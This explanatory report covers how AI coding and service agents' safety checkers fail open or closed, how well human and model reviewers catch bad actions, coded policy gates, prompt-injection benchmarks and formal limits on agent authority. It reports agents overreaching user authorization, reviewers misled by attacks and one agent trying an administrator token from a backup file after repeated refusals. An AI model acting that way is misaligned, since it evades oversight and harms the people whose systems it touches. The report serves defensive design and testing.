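Claude Code fails closed when some prompts go unanswered. By default in auto mode, when it recognizes an attempt to delete a critical folder, it shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown. If the user doesn't respond in time, Claude Code denies the command, and the agent can continue with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further commands of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message.

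#### The exception for subagents

Claude can hand part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that works separately and sends back a report. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, the subagent's actions in the usual order, and the work and the report at the end.

If the classifier is unavailable for the final review, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a note that the main agent should verify the work before acting on it. If the classifier flags the work or the report, or a separate safety check refuses the review, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top.

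This step fails open, but the stakes are lower than for an action because the subagent's commands have already gone through the normal checks, and so will anything the main agent does after reading the report. The remaining risk is that a misleading report influences the main agent. The only protection against that is a written note, which the main agent may not follow, whereas it can't run a command that Claude Code has denied.

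### Why auto mode sets broad allow rules aside

The software checks rules before it runs the classifier, so a broad allow rule can leave the classifier with almost nothing to review. For example, a programmer who got tired of prompts in Manual mode might have stored a rule that allows every command beginning with "python". Python can delete files, send data over the network and start other programs, so this rule effectively allows everything.

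When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that let arbitrary code run, and restores them when the session leaves that mode. These include rules that allow all shell commands, interpreters such as Python with any arguments, package managers' "run" commands and starting subagents. This makes sense because the user stored those rules when her only alternative was to answer prompts herself, and she may have wanted to avoid the prompts without giving up all review.

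Narrow rules, such as one for running the test suite, stay in effect. Anthropic acknowledges that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument that its author didn't foresee. The classifyAllShell setting suspends every allow rule for shell commands and sends all those commands to the classifier, except the critical deletions that Claude Code handles separately.

Turning that setting on slows each command and makes the agent more dependent on the classifier, because a classifier outage then stops the test suite too. A team might reasonably turn it on for an agent with access to live systems and leave it off for one that works on a disposable copy.

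The classifier has a list of allowed exceptions, written in ordinary language, that developers can add to. These exceptions can override the company's ordinary block rules, but not the deny rules that the company sets centrally in the permission system, because Claude Code applies those before consulting the classifier. They also can't override the classifier's "hard_deny" rules, and developers can't remove the hard_deny rules that the company sets centrally. But the classifier still has to interpret hard_deny rules, and Anthropic recommends central deny rules for actions that must never run. To cap the agent's permissions, the company therefore needs central deny rules and limits outside Claude Code.

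### OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs with network access off by default, according to the company's *Agent approvals & security*. On a user's own computer, the operating system confines Codex to a sandbox, a restricted area that usually contains only the current project. An approval policy determines when Codex must ask before acting.

With OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent answers some approval requests in place of the user. OpenAI says this changes who reviews a request but grants no permissions, because the sandbox stays the same and the reviewer agent considers only actions that would otherwise have waited for a person.

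*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. At those proportions, a reviewer outage would leave about 7% of actions without a verdict. Failing closed is therefore much less disruptive when the sandbox covers most of the work.

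OpenAI's documentation is less explicit than Anthropic's about missing verdicts. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the main agent that a timeout doesn't prove an action unsafe, but OpenAI doesn't explicitly say whether the action then runs. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), a third-party blog post, reports that Codex denies the request when a review fails because of an API error, a malformed reply or a timeout. This fail-closed behavior seems plausible given the rest of the design, but the claim isn't OpenAI's own.

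Vaughan also describes an early bug in which an error from Microsoft's Azure service produced a review that was marked completed but contained no assessment. A harness that checked only the "completed" mark could have treated this as a normal result. Vaughan reports that Codex's developers fixed the cause of the faulty reviews and kept denial as the default. He adds that Codex records failed reviews as events, so an auditor can count them.

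Codex handles repeated denials more strictly than Claude Code does in unattended runs. It interrupts the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. Trębacz and colleagues say the automatic stop is meant to make Codex less likely to game the reviewer. But Codex's rolling window drops old denials, while Claude Code's limit of 20 applies to the total for the whole session. The running total is better at catching widely spaced denials, but it will also interrupt more long sessions in which nothing is wrong.

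The user can override a denial in Codex, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action, which makes it much narrower than an allow rule. The reviewer receives notice of the user's approval and may still refuse the action.

Both companies warn against relying on these reviewers alone. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. OpenAI's reviewer checks only requests to act outside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues found during testing that attackers could mislead it into approving some commands.

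### AWS guidance on reviewers and default-deny rules

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* is guidance for companies that build their own agents, so it recommends designs instead of describing one program's behavior. It sorts actions into three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions without asking, keeps the operator informed of medium-risk actions as they run, and needs a person's explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. The shop might put order lookups in the first tier, changes to a delivery date in the second and refunds in the third.

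AWS lists approval without a time limit as a mistake, because the agent may wait forever for a reviewer who is away. It recommends sending the request to a second reviewer after a timeout, or falling back to a "safe default", which it leaves the builder to define. For a refund, the default should be not to send the money, because AWS requires explicit approval for high-risk actions.

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* places the automatic check, which comes before the human one, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, so that the model can't get around it with persuasive text. The gateway applies rules written in Cedar, a policy language, and denies any call that no rule permits. It also denies a call that one rule permits and another forbids. For example, if the shop permitted refunds up to $50 but forbade all refunds on gift cards, the gateway would deny a $20 gift-card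 refund.

A default-deny policy, like Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, doesn't specify what happens when the gateway can't reach the rule engine, so a builder has to set and test that behavior separately.

AWS also suggests running new rules in a log-only mode first. The gateway records the decision it would have made on each real call, without enforcing it. This helps the team find rules that would block legitimate work. But if the team forgets to switch to enforcement, the gateway will keep allowing calls that it logs as denied.

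The AWS guidance recommends alerts for a spike in authorization failures and a quarterly review to remove unused permissions. It also recommends that timeouts trigger an escalation, so that an absent reviewer doesn't block legitimate work. Failing closed can block legitimate requests without anyone responsible noticing, and together these recommendations address that weakness.

### A study of 40 open-source agents

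Documentation describes what a maker intends one version of a program to do. Claude Code's failure behavior has changed several times within the 2.1 series, so an article about an earlier release may now be wrong. Documentation also doesn't show how often a checker fails in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* claims that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval, but this overall result doesn't measure how often checks return no verdict.

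The code may not match the documentation, either. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one open-source coding agent's documentation called a feature "sandboxed" although the code ran it with no sandbox and no approval. The study examined 40 popular open-source agents, totaling 13.4 million lines of code, and found 496 call sites, places where the program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply.

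Only some of these call sites determine whether an action may run. Others select a tool, summarize a conversation or write a report. The study therefore covers how programs handle model replies in general, including in permission checks.

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so Weng and colleagues needed an independent list of the checks each call site should have. This list, which they call the expected contract, covers conditions before the call, instructions in the request and conditions on the reply.

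If their method were applied to the shop's refund checker, one analyst would read the code and write a job description, such as "decide whether this refund may go out", leaving out how the code currently does it. A second analyst would see only the description and list what the job requires: the order must exist, the refund can't exceed the price, and an error must not count as approval. A third would see only the code and list the checks it performs. A fourth would compare the two lists.

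The study's analysts were AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The study separated their work because someone who reads the code first tends to overlook whatever its programmer overlooked. The second analyst could include a requirement only after giving an example of a failure that would happen without it. It also had to leave out any requirement that would reject legitimate behavior.

Three human reviewers then made 17,428 judgments on the agents' work, and they agreed closely with each other. All three were also study authors, so the review wasn't fully independent. The writer of the job descriptions had seen the code, so the descriptions could also have carried over some of its assumptions. Reviewers who hadn't seen the code flagged 48 descriptions for this reason, but excluding the affected cases changed the share of unmet requirements by less than one percentage point.

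#### Checks that cover too little

At 82% of the call sites, the code ran checks both before and after the model call. But only 26 of the 492 sites that the study could score (5.3%) met their whole expected contract. The programs did not fully meet 63% of the 2,699 expected requirements.

The 5.3% figure is low partly because a site fails if it misses even one requirement. Sites have about 5.5 requirements each, so if misses were independent, even programs that met 90% of their requirements would get only about 56% of sites fully right. The median site, perhaps a fairer measure, met one third of its contract.

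In most of these gaps, a check existed but covered only some values, conditions or paths through the program. The programs were better at checking a reply's form than its meaning. For example, the shop's harness might confirm that a reply is valid data with an "amount" field but never compare the amount with the order.

About half of the model outputs could affect which operations ran next or were run as code, and 73% of these never reached a person. The call sites for this half had gaps in 61% of requirements, about the same as the 66% at other call sites.

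The study also looked for limits that hold without any check because the model lacks the tool or permission. Where the expected contract called for such a limit, the programs had one only 25% of the time. More often, they gave the model the ability and then tried to check how the model used it. This works poorly when a checker fails. A launch agent with no refund tool can't issue a refund even if its checker breaks.

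### Errors that become approvals

Weng and colleagues use the term "fail-open handling" for code that should reject an invalid reply but instead substitutes a default or passes the failure on as a normal result. They found 146 such gaps in 30 of the 40 systems. The category is a little wider than failing open at a permission check, because it also covers defaults in ordinary tasks.

A requirement counted as "conflicting" when the code allowed exactly what the requirement forbids. Of the 130 conflicting cases, 57 (44%) came from fail-open handling.

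The main example is an optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. When a user turns it on, the program asks a model whether a proposed tool call follows a security policy. The model should answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user".

In the version studied, the check returned "allow" if the model's reply was empty or unparseable, or if the request failed. Five of the function's six exit paths allowed the call.

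Gemini CLI had two further guards that would have blocked a call if a checker reported an error. But when the request to the model failed, the policy check caught the error and returned an ordinary "allow", so neither guard blocked the call. Someone reviewing either guard alone would have concluded that the program failed closed.

This is the same fault as Cloudflare's bot scores of zero, but it also disabled the later guards. A separate value for "no verdict" therefore has to pass unchanged through every layer, and only the last step before the action should turn it into a refusal or an escalation.

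A single function can also contain both defaults. STORM, a system that writes research articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests an answer of "Yes." or "No." STORM rejects the topic if the request fails with an error, but approves it if the reply begins with anything other than "No", even if the reply is a refusal to answer. The programmer apparently considered what happens when the model can't be reached, but not when it gives an unexpected answer.

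A correct verdict also has no effect if the program ignores it. In one browser agent, the policy engine denied a click, but the code that performed the click never read the denial. The denial therefore served only as a log entry, as in AWS's log-only mode.

#### How often failing open led to a workable attack

A gap in a contract doesn't always matter when the program runs, because another check may catch the problem or nothing important may depend on the value. Weng and colleagues therefore traced each gap by hand to see whether a bad model reply could cause real harm. They counted a gap as technically exploitable if a bad value could reach code that would act on it, then considered whether adding the missing check would block or narrow that path.

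| Kind of gap | Gaps found | Technically exploitable | Missing check would break or narrow the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open handling | 146 | 23 | 1 |
| Proposed action not checked against the allowed set | 138 | 26 | 23 |
| Check present on some paths only | 101 | 30 | 23 |
| All kinds, including seven others | 1,697 | 290 | 114 |

Of the 146 fail-open gaps, 23 affected an output that lay on a workable path to harm. Failing closed would have left the path just as open in 22 of those cases, and would have narrowed it without removing it in the other. Missing checks on the proposed action itself mattered far more. Based on these figures, a team with limited time should first make sure its agent can run only the actions it is supposed to have.

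But the result understates the risk of failing open during an outage. The researchers considered attackers who control text the model reads, and models that make mistakes on their own. They didn't consider someone who takes the checker offline while bad refunds are waiting. Their screening also excluded gaps that appear only in non-default configurations. Gemini CLI's policy check is optional, so the screening may have excluded their clearest example of failing open.

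The study covers one version of each program, and makers of closed-source agents may do better or worse. The code also can't show how often a company's checker times out, which optional checks its staff have turned on, or whether anyone answers the escalations.

A team can at least test what its own agent does when a check gives no verdict, much as the Chrome developer did in 2011 by answering every certificate check with an error. The programmer can disconnect the checker on a test copy of the shop's system, have the agent propose a $1 refund to a dummy account, and see whether the refund goes through. She can repeat this with an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a reviewer who never responds. In Gemini CLI, a test like this would have shown the tool call going through despite the two guards.

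## Controlled experiments: how well reviewers and coded gates catch bad actions

Fail-up depends on the reviewer deciding well. The earlier cost comparison for the shop's refunds used a hypothetical reviewer who missed one bad refund in ten. In the largest experiment on people approving an agent's actions, the reviewers did much worse.

### People approving commands in long sessions

In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured.

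The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% for commands that came early in a session to about 5% for those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

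| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed, they would have caught six of the 116 bad ones, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If they had been free to overrule the classifier's blocks, they would have released 800 of the 937 bad commands it stopped. Reviewers would probably do better in a real escalation because they would know that a checker had objected, which the testers did not know.

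Suppose the shop's checker is down, half of the proposed refunds are bad, and the manager misses 86% of the bad ones, as the testers did. Fail-up then costs $2 + 0.5 × 0.864 × $500 = $218 per refund, compared with $27 with the invented reviewer. Failing open costs $250 and failing closed costs $1, so asking this manager is only slightly better than not checking at all.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to refunds. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would not have lost anything if a command destroyed a database. Each session contained one dangerous command among many harmless ones, and people may look harder when half of what they see is suspicious. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster, so fatigue may not explain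 the whole decline. Because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%, readers would also need to know how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the study, which the article doesn't report.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Unlike testers in an experiment, these users had something at stake, but they chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

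### What the classifier misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests of an earlier version of the classifier. It let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

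In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to Claude overwriting the shared history, but the classifier may treat the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix that was worth its side effects.

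The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and found that restoring both the explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. A human reviewer might also decide better without reading the agent's case for an action.

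The classifier is itself a two-step escalation system. A fast model call makes a yes-or-no decision and errs toward blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower call reasons about the same action and can release it.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast step alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the slower step more than doubled the misses, even though it reasons more carefully. It reviews only the actions that the fast step blocked, so it can release bad actions by mistake but can't catch any that the fast step missed. It also released about 810 of the 10,000 harmless actions, which is probably worth the extra misses when dangerous actions are rare.

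A fail-up reviewer sees only actions that failing closed would have stopped, so her review can't stop any more bad actions than failing closed does, and it may let some through. The benefit of asking her is that she can approve the good actions.

#### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of those attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though some of that improvement comes from attacks Anthropic had already studied. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use, since Apollo designed the attacks to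 find weaknesses.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This result reveals little about the classifier, because the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks: only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off. The comparison for OpenAI's Codex is more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a drop of about 70%. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer agent may not account for the whole drop. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

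An outside researcher later reported a working attack on auto mode. Simon Willison accepts on his weblog that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier allowed in the tester study.

### Rules written in code

A coded gate checks an agent's actions using ordinary program rules. Two research teams tested such gates on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent handles bookings or orders. The agent receives a written policy, but many of its tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. An agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable ticket and report success.

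*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) introduces four gates for the airline version. The gates check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the rules, whether the number of passengers stays the same, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it. Each gate compares the proposed call with the database and either allows it or returns a reason for refusing.

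Reddy and colleagues ran 50 tasks five times each with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Without gates, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. The gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. The researchers counted completed tasks, so they give no violation rates with and without the gates.

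The researchers checked how often each gate was right by comparing its refusals with the benchmark's correct solutions. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it refused a call. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of its 42 refusals, and the other 40 blocked calls that the correct solution needed. Removing the baggage gate improved task success. Both gates always give the same answer for the same case, so consistency alone is not evidence that a rule is correct.

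In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gated agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs across several settings, while agents without gates did so in at most one of 16. The gate checks the booking itself, not the customer's account of it.

If one of these gates crashes, though, the call goes ahead. Reddy and colleagues chose this fail-open default so that bugs in the gates wouldn't block legitimate work. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a company that copied the code would also get the default.

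#### Gates compiled from a written policy

Writing gates by hand takes time, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn a policy into candidate rules, then ran mechanical checks to repair or reject the faulty ones. In a test with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never work. One retail rule blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer.

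Yu and colleagues measured violations by applying a separate, handwritten set of rules to the records of each run. In the airline tasks, 66.3% of the agent's changes broke the policy without a gate, compared with 2.6% with one. In the retail tasks, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Much of the drop depends on how the policy's confirmation clause is read. If one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, the gate lowers the rate from 36.8% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 13.6% to 5.3% in the retail tasks.

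The gated airline agent also made fewer changes, 116 compared with 353. It still completed 47.6% of its tasks, up from 39.2%, but the gain was statistically clear only when a task had to succeed in two, three or four runs. Retail success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could be chance.

Yu and colleagues looked for wrong refusals in runs that had succeeded without the gate. They gave a second model 109 calls from those runs that the gate would have refused, and it judged 57 of them permissible. In 48 of the 57, the dispute was over whether one "yes" could cover several changes. In six, the records supported the gate. In the other three, the gate was clearly wrong because it had treated a permitted cabin upgrade as a forbidden flight change. A fourth mistake of this kind turned up later.

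#### The cost to ordinary work

The downside was greater on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the files and messages an agent reads. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings, because AgentDojo doesn't include policies.

| Setting | Attacks that succeed: no gate → gate | Ordinary tasks completed: no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
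| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The main rule allows the agent to act only on people, accounts and links that the user has named (for payments, also accounts in the transaction history). Many ordinary Slack tasks break this rule. If a user asks for a summary of the article Bob posted, the agent has to open a link it found in a message. An attacker wants the agent to do the same thing, and the gate has no information to distinguish the two cases.

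In 8 of 288 banking attack runs, the agent sent an injected payment to someone already in the account's history, which the policy allows. The user hadn't asked for these payments, but AgentDojo doesn't count them as successful attacks, so the banking figure is still zero.

#### How the wording of a rule sets its default

NOMOS uses two kinds of rule, which behave differently when a fact is missing. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while some condition is true, so the call runs if the gate can't establish the condition. A "precondition" blocks a call until a condition is true, so a missing fact keeps the call blocked. For example, the shop could write "no refund if the order is flagged as fraud" or "no refund until the order has passed a fraud check". If the fraud service returns nothing, the first wording allows refunds and the second blocks them.

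In one version of Yu and colleagues' Slack rules, the compiler attached a rule about unknown recipients to tools that have no recipient field. The condition was never true, so the rule never blocked anything, and attacks got through in 15 of 105 runs. A broader rule stopped all of the attacks but cut ordinary task success from 57.1% to 14.3%.

A policy clause with no rule also fails open, because NOMOS allows any call that no rule blocks. Of the 40 violations left in the retail tasks, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules.

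Coded gates have a clear advantage over model-based ones in avoiding missing verdicts. The NOMOS gate takes about three microseconds per decision and doesn't call a model, so it has little opportunity to time out. A model-based verifier that Yu and colleagues built for comparison achieved similar task success but needed 347 model calls over 250 runs, any of which could have failed. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether guard models respect authorization, and one model returned an invalid answer on 67 of 160 inputs (42%). That model hit its four-token output limit on every input, so the rate is hardly typical, but it shows how much a small configuration choice can matter.

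### Handing the task to a stronger agent

The reviewer can also be a more capable model. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup in which a small, cheap agent started each task and Claude Opus 5 took over when the small agent seemed likely to fail. The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop software.

LEASH estimates the risk of failure from the small model's hidden states, the internal numbers that the model computes as it works. The researchers first ran the small agent on a separate set of tasks and recorded its hidden states in successes and failures. For a new hidden state *h*, the score is

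*u*(*h*) = *d*²(*h*, successes) − *d*²(*h*, failures)

where *d* is the distance to the average of each group, adjusted for how much the states normally vary. A high score means that the current state looks more like past failures.

Wang and colleagues wanted to hand over 25% of tasks at the start and 50% overall, so they set the starting threshold at the score that the riskiest quarter of the separate tasks exceeded. To reach 50%, the check during the task had to catch one in three of the remaining tasks. Because a single high score triggers a handover, they set the second threshold using each task's highest score.

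In the actual test, the share of tasks handed over ranged from 43% to 64%:

| Small agent | Tasks handed over | Success alone | Success with random handover | Success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 45% | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64% | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron-3 | 43% | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% |

Opus 5 alone completed 72.9% of the tasks at about $0.51 each. LEASH with Qwen3.5 matched it at $0.41.

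Only part of the lead over random handover comes from choosing the right tasks. Opus 5 also acts as a manager that divides each task into steps and checks progress, even while the small agent is working. After a handover, the small model keeps monitoring, and a high score makes Opus 5 reconsider its next action. Without this monitoring, the success rate with Qwen3.5 was 67.9%, still above random handover.

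The warning score during a task is fairly weak at separating steps that led to failure from steps that led to success. Its rating was 0.61 for Nemotron-3 and 0.58 for Qwen3.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a much stronger agent available.

LEASH supports fail-up when a task is too hard for the small agent. It doesn't test whether the stronger agent is better at refusing actions it shouldn't take. Refunding a fraudster can be an easy task, in which case the small agent would pay the refund without showing any sign of difficulty.

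### When to deny and when to escalate

If a rule depends on a fact in the database, such as whether the shop has already refunded an order, the gate should refuse actions that break the rule without sending them to a person for review. A reviewer would add little and might overrule a correct refusal, since the dishonest customer in the airline task could tell the reviewer the same story.

Escalation makes more sense when a person has a fact that the gate lacks. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. Yu and colleagues' gate refuses the payment because an attacker could have written the bill. The user could check the account number against an earlier bill from the same company. The first version of the banking policy required a separate confirmation, but the researchers removed this requirement because AgentDojo has no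 user to confirm. Their results therefore don't show how many more ordinary tasks the agent would complete with confirmation, or how many attacks users would approve.

Refusals also need a limit, because agents respond to them in different ways. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five runs. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a gate refused seven times to let a coding agent purge a calendar. The agent reported that the gate had blocked every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup file. A booking agent in the NOMOS tests behaved better. When the gate refused to let it retry a failed booking, it passed the customer to a human and named the rule that had stopped it. Auto mode switches to asking the user after repeated blocks, which is a reasonable way to handle the bad cases as long as the user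 learns what the checker refused and why.

The reviewer's attention is also limited. If the shop's manager handles 15 refunds an hour, she reaches her fiftieth after about three hours and 20 minutes. The shop could use LEASH's method to set the threshold so that only the riskiest 5% of refunds reach her. It would still need the cap on her queue, because an attack would push many more refunds over that threshold.

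How much to escalate depends on how often the reviewer misses bad actions. Suppose the checker will be down for days and each delayed honest refund now costs the shop $20, because customers leave. Asking the manager costs $2 per refund plus the losses from bad refunds she misses. If she misses 10% of bad refunds, asking her is cheaper than failing closed when fewer than about 26% of proposed refunds are bad. If she misses 86%, that threshold falls to about 4%. The shop can measure her miss rate with Anthropic's method, by occasionally placing a fake bad refund in her queue and recording whether she approves it.

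## Formal models: how authority can grow without passing a fixed limit

A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time can allow something nobody intended. Suppose the shop lets its agent read customer records to answer questions, and later lets it email outside addresses so it can write to couriers. Each permission is reasonable, but an agent that holds both can email the customer list to a stranger. To make it do so, an attacker only needs to get an instruction into a message that the agent reads.

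A role with *n* permissions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 permissions make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Whoever approves the twentieth permission also approves 19 new pairs, although the request probably lists only one permission. Some leaks need three steps, and 20 permissions make 1,140 groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, which makes the few dangerous ones easy to miss.

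Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that software can't, in general, list exactly what an agent could do once the agent can run shell commands, because a command can start any program and no method predicts what every program will do. A checker can overestimate what the agent could do, but it will then block some harmless work.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends writing permission rules as code, so that an organization can verify that many separate grants are still safe in combination. It doesn't give a method for that check, and a 1976 result shows why a general method is hard to find.

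### The 1976 result on leaking rights

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a program can ever obtain a right it doesn't have now. They described a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table. Each one first checks for certain rights, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users, programs and objects.

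Suppose one of the shop's rules lets anyone who can edit the staff list add a member to the returns team, and another lets members of that team issue refunds. The agent can edit the staff list because it keeps the holiday schedule. Neither rule alone gives the agent the right to issue refunds, but the agent can gain that right by adding itself to the team.

A command "leaks" a right when it puts that right in a cell that didn't contain it. Many leaks are harmless, such as sharing a file. To find the harmful ones, Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted people from the table before asking whether a right can leak. Otherwise the shop's refund right could always leak, because the head of support could grant it herself.

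They proved that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every set of commands and every starting table. Their proof uses commands that imitate an arbitrary computer program and store its memory in a chain of table entries. One chosen right leaks if and only if the program reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict the leak could therefore also predict whether any program reaches its final state, which is known to be impossible.

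The result depends on what the commands can do:

- If every command performs just one operation, an algorithm exists. The researchers call such systems "not terribly realistic", and even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.
- If no command can create new users, programs or objects, the question is decidable but probably impractical in the worst cases. A table with 10 rows, 20 columns and five possible rights has 1,000 yes-or-no entries, and so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states.
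- If commands never delete anything, the question is still undecidable, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper that don't affect its main result. One is in a proof about how hard the single-operation case is, and the other is in a conversion between two versions of the question.

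Some systems can still be checked. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that other researchers described a specific system in the same year whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. An agent that can't change anyone's permissions or create other agents is an even simpler case. It can't leak any right, because it can't alter the table. An agent that starts subagents and hands them credentials is much closer to the hard case. For a shop, restricting what the agent can change is probably easier than analyzing every sequence of changes.

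The 1976 question also doesn't cover data leaks. When the agent reads the customer list and emails it to a stranger, no cell in the table changes, so a system can pass this test and still leak all its data.

### How a fixed ceiling works

Zhang and Zhang don't try to predict how an agent's authority will grow. They put all growth under a limit that a user sets in advance. Their model works on effects, such as "pay a refund on this account", instead of on tool names, and it has six steps:

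1. A user issues a grant with a ceiling *B*, the set of all effects the agent may ever cause under that grant.
2. The grant sets a starting authority *P*₀ somewhere inside *B*.
3. It lists the kinds of change to the agent or its situation that the grant survives. This list is the transition envelope.
4. Later, the software around the agent can propose a different active authority. A proposal that only removes permissions always succeeds. Any other proposal needs the evidence that the grant specifies, even if it just swaps one permission for another.
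5. The checker keeps only the part of the proposal that lies inside the ceiling, so the new active authority is *P* = proposal ∩ *B*.
6. Before each action, the checker confirms that every change so far is in the envelope and that the requested effects lie inside *P*. It also applies any limits on the task, the number of actions and delegation to subagents.

Nothing that happens while the agent is working can change *B*. Only a new grant from the user can replace it.

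### The non-amplification theorem

According to the theorem, changes to an agent can't produce any protected effect outside the ceilings that users have issued. Here a protected effect is one that the checker is supposed to control. The proof follows a single action *a* that the checker has allowed, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

actual effects of *a* ⊆ requested effects of *a* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

The first step holds because the model assumes that an action never does more than the checker can detect in the request. The second holds because the checker allows only requests inside *P*, and the third holds because step 5 removed everything outside *B*. If every protected effect comes from an action the checker allowed, then each one lies inside a ceiling. The same argument covers subagents because a subagent's authority must lie inside its parent's.

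The proof is short because the assumptions do most of the work. Each one can fail in a real shop:

| Assumption | How it could fail at the shop |
|---|---|
| Every protected effect passes through the checker | The agent finds a payment password in a file and calls the payment system directly |
| An action does no more than its request shows | A new version of the refund tool also sends the customer's address to its publisher |
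| Active and delegated authority stay inside a user's ceiling | A subagent hired to sort photos inherits the main agent's full-access payment key |
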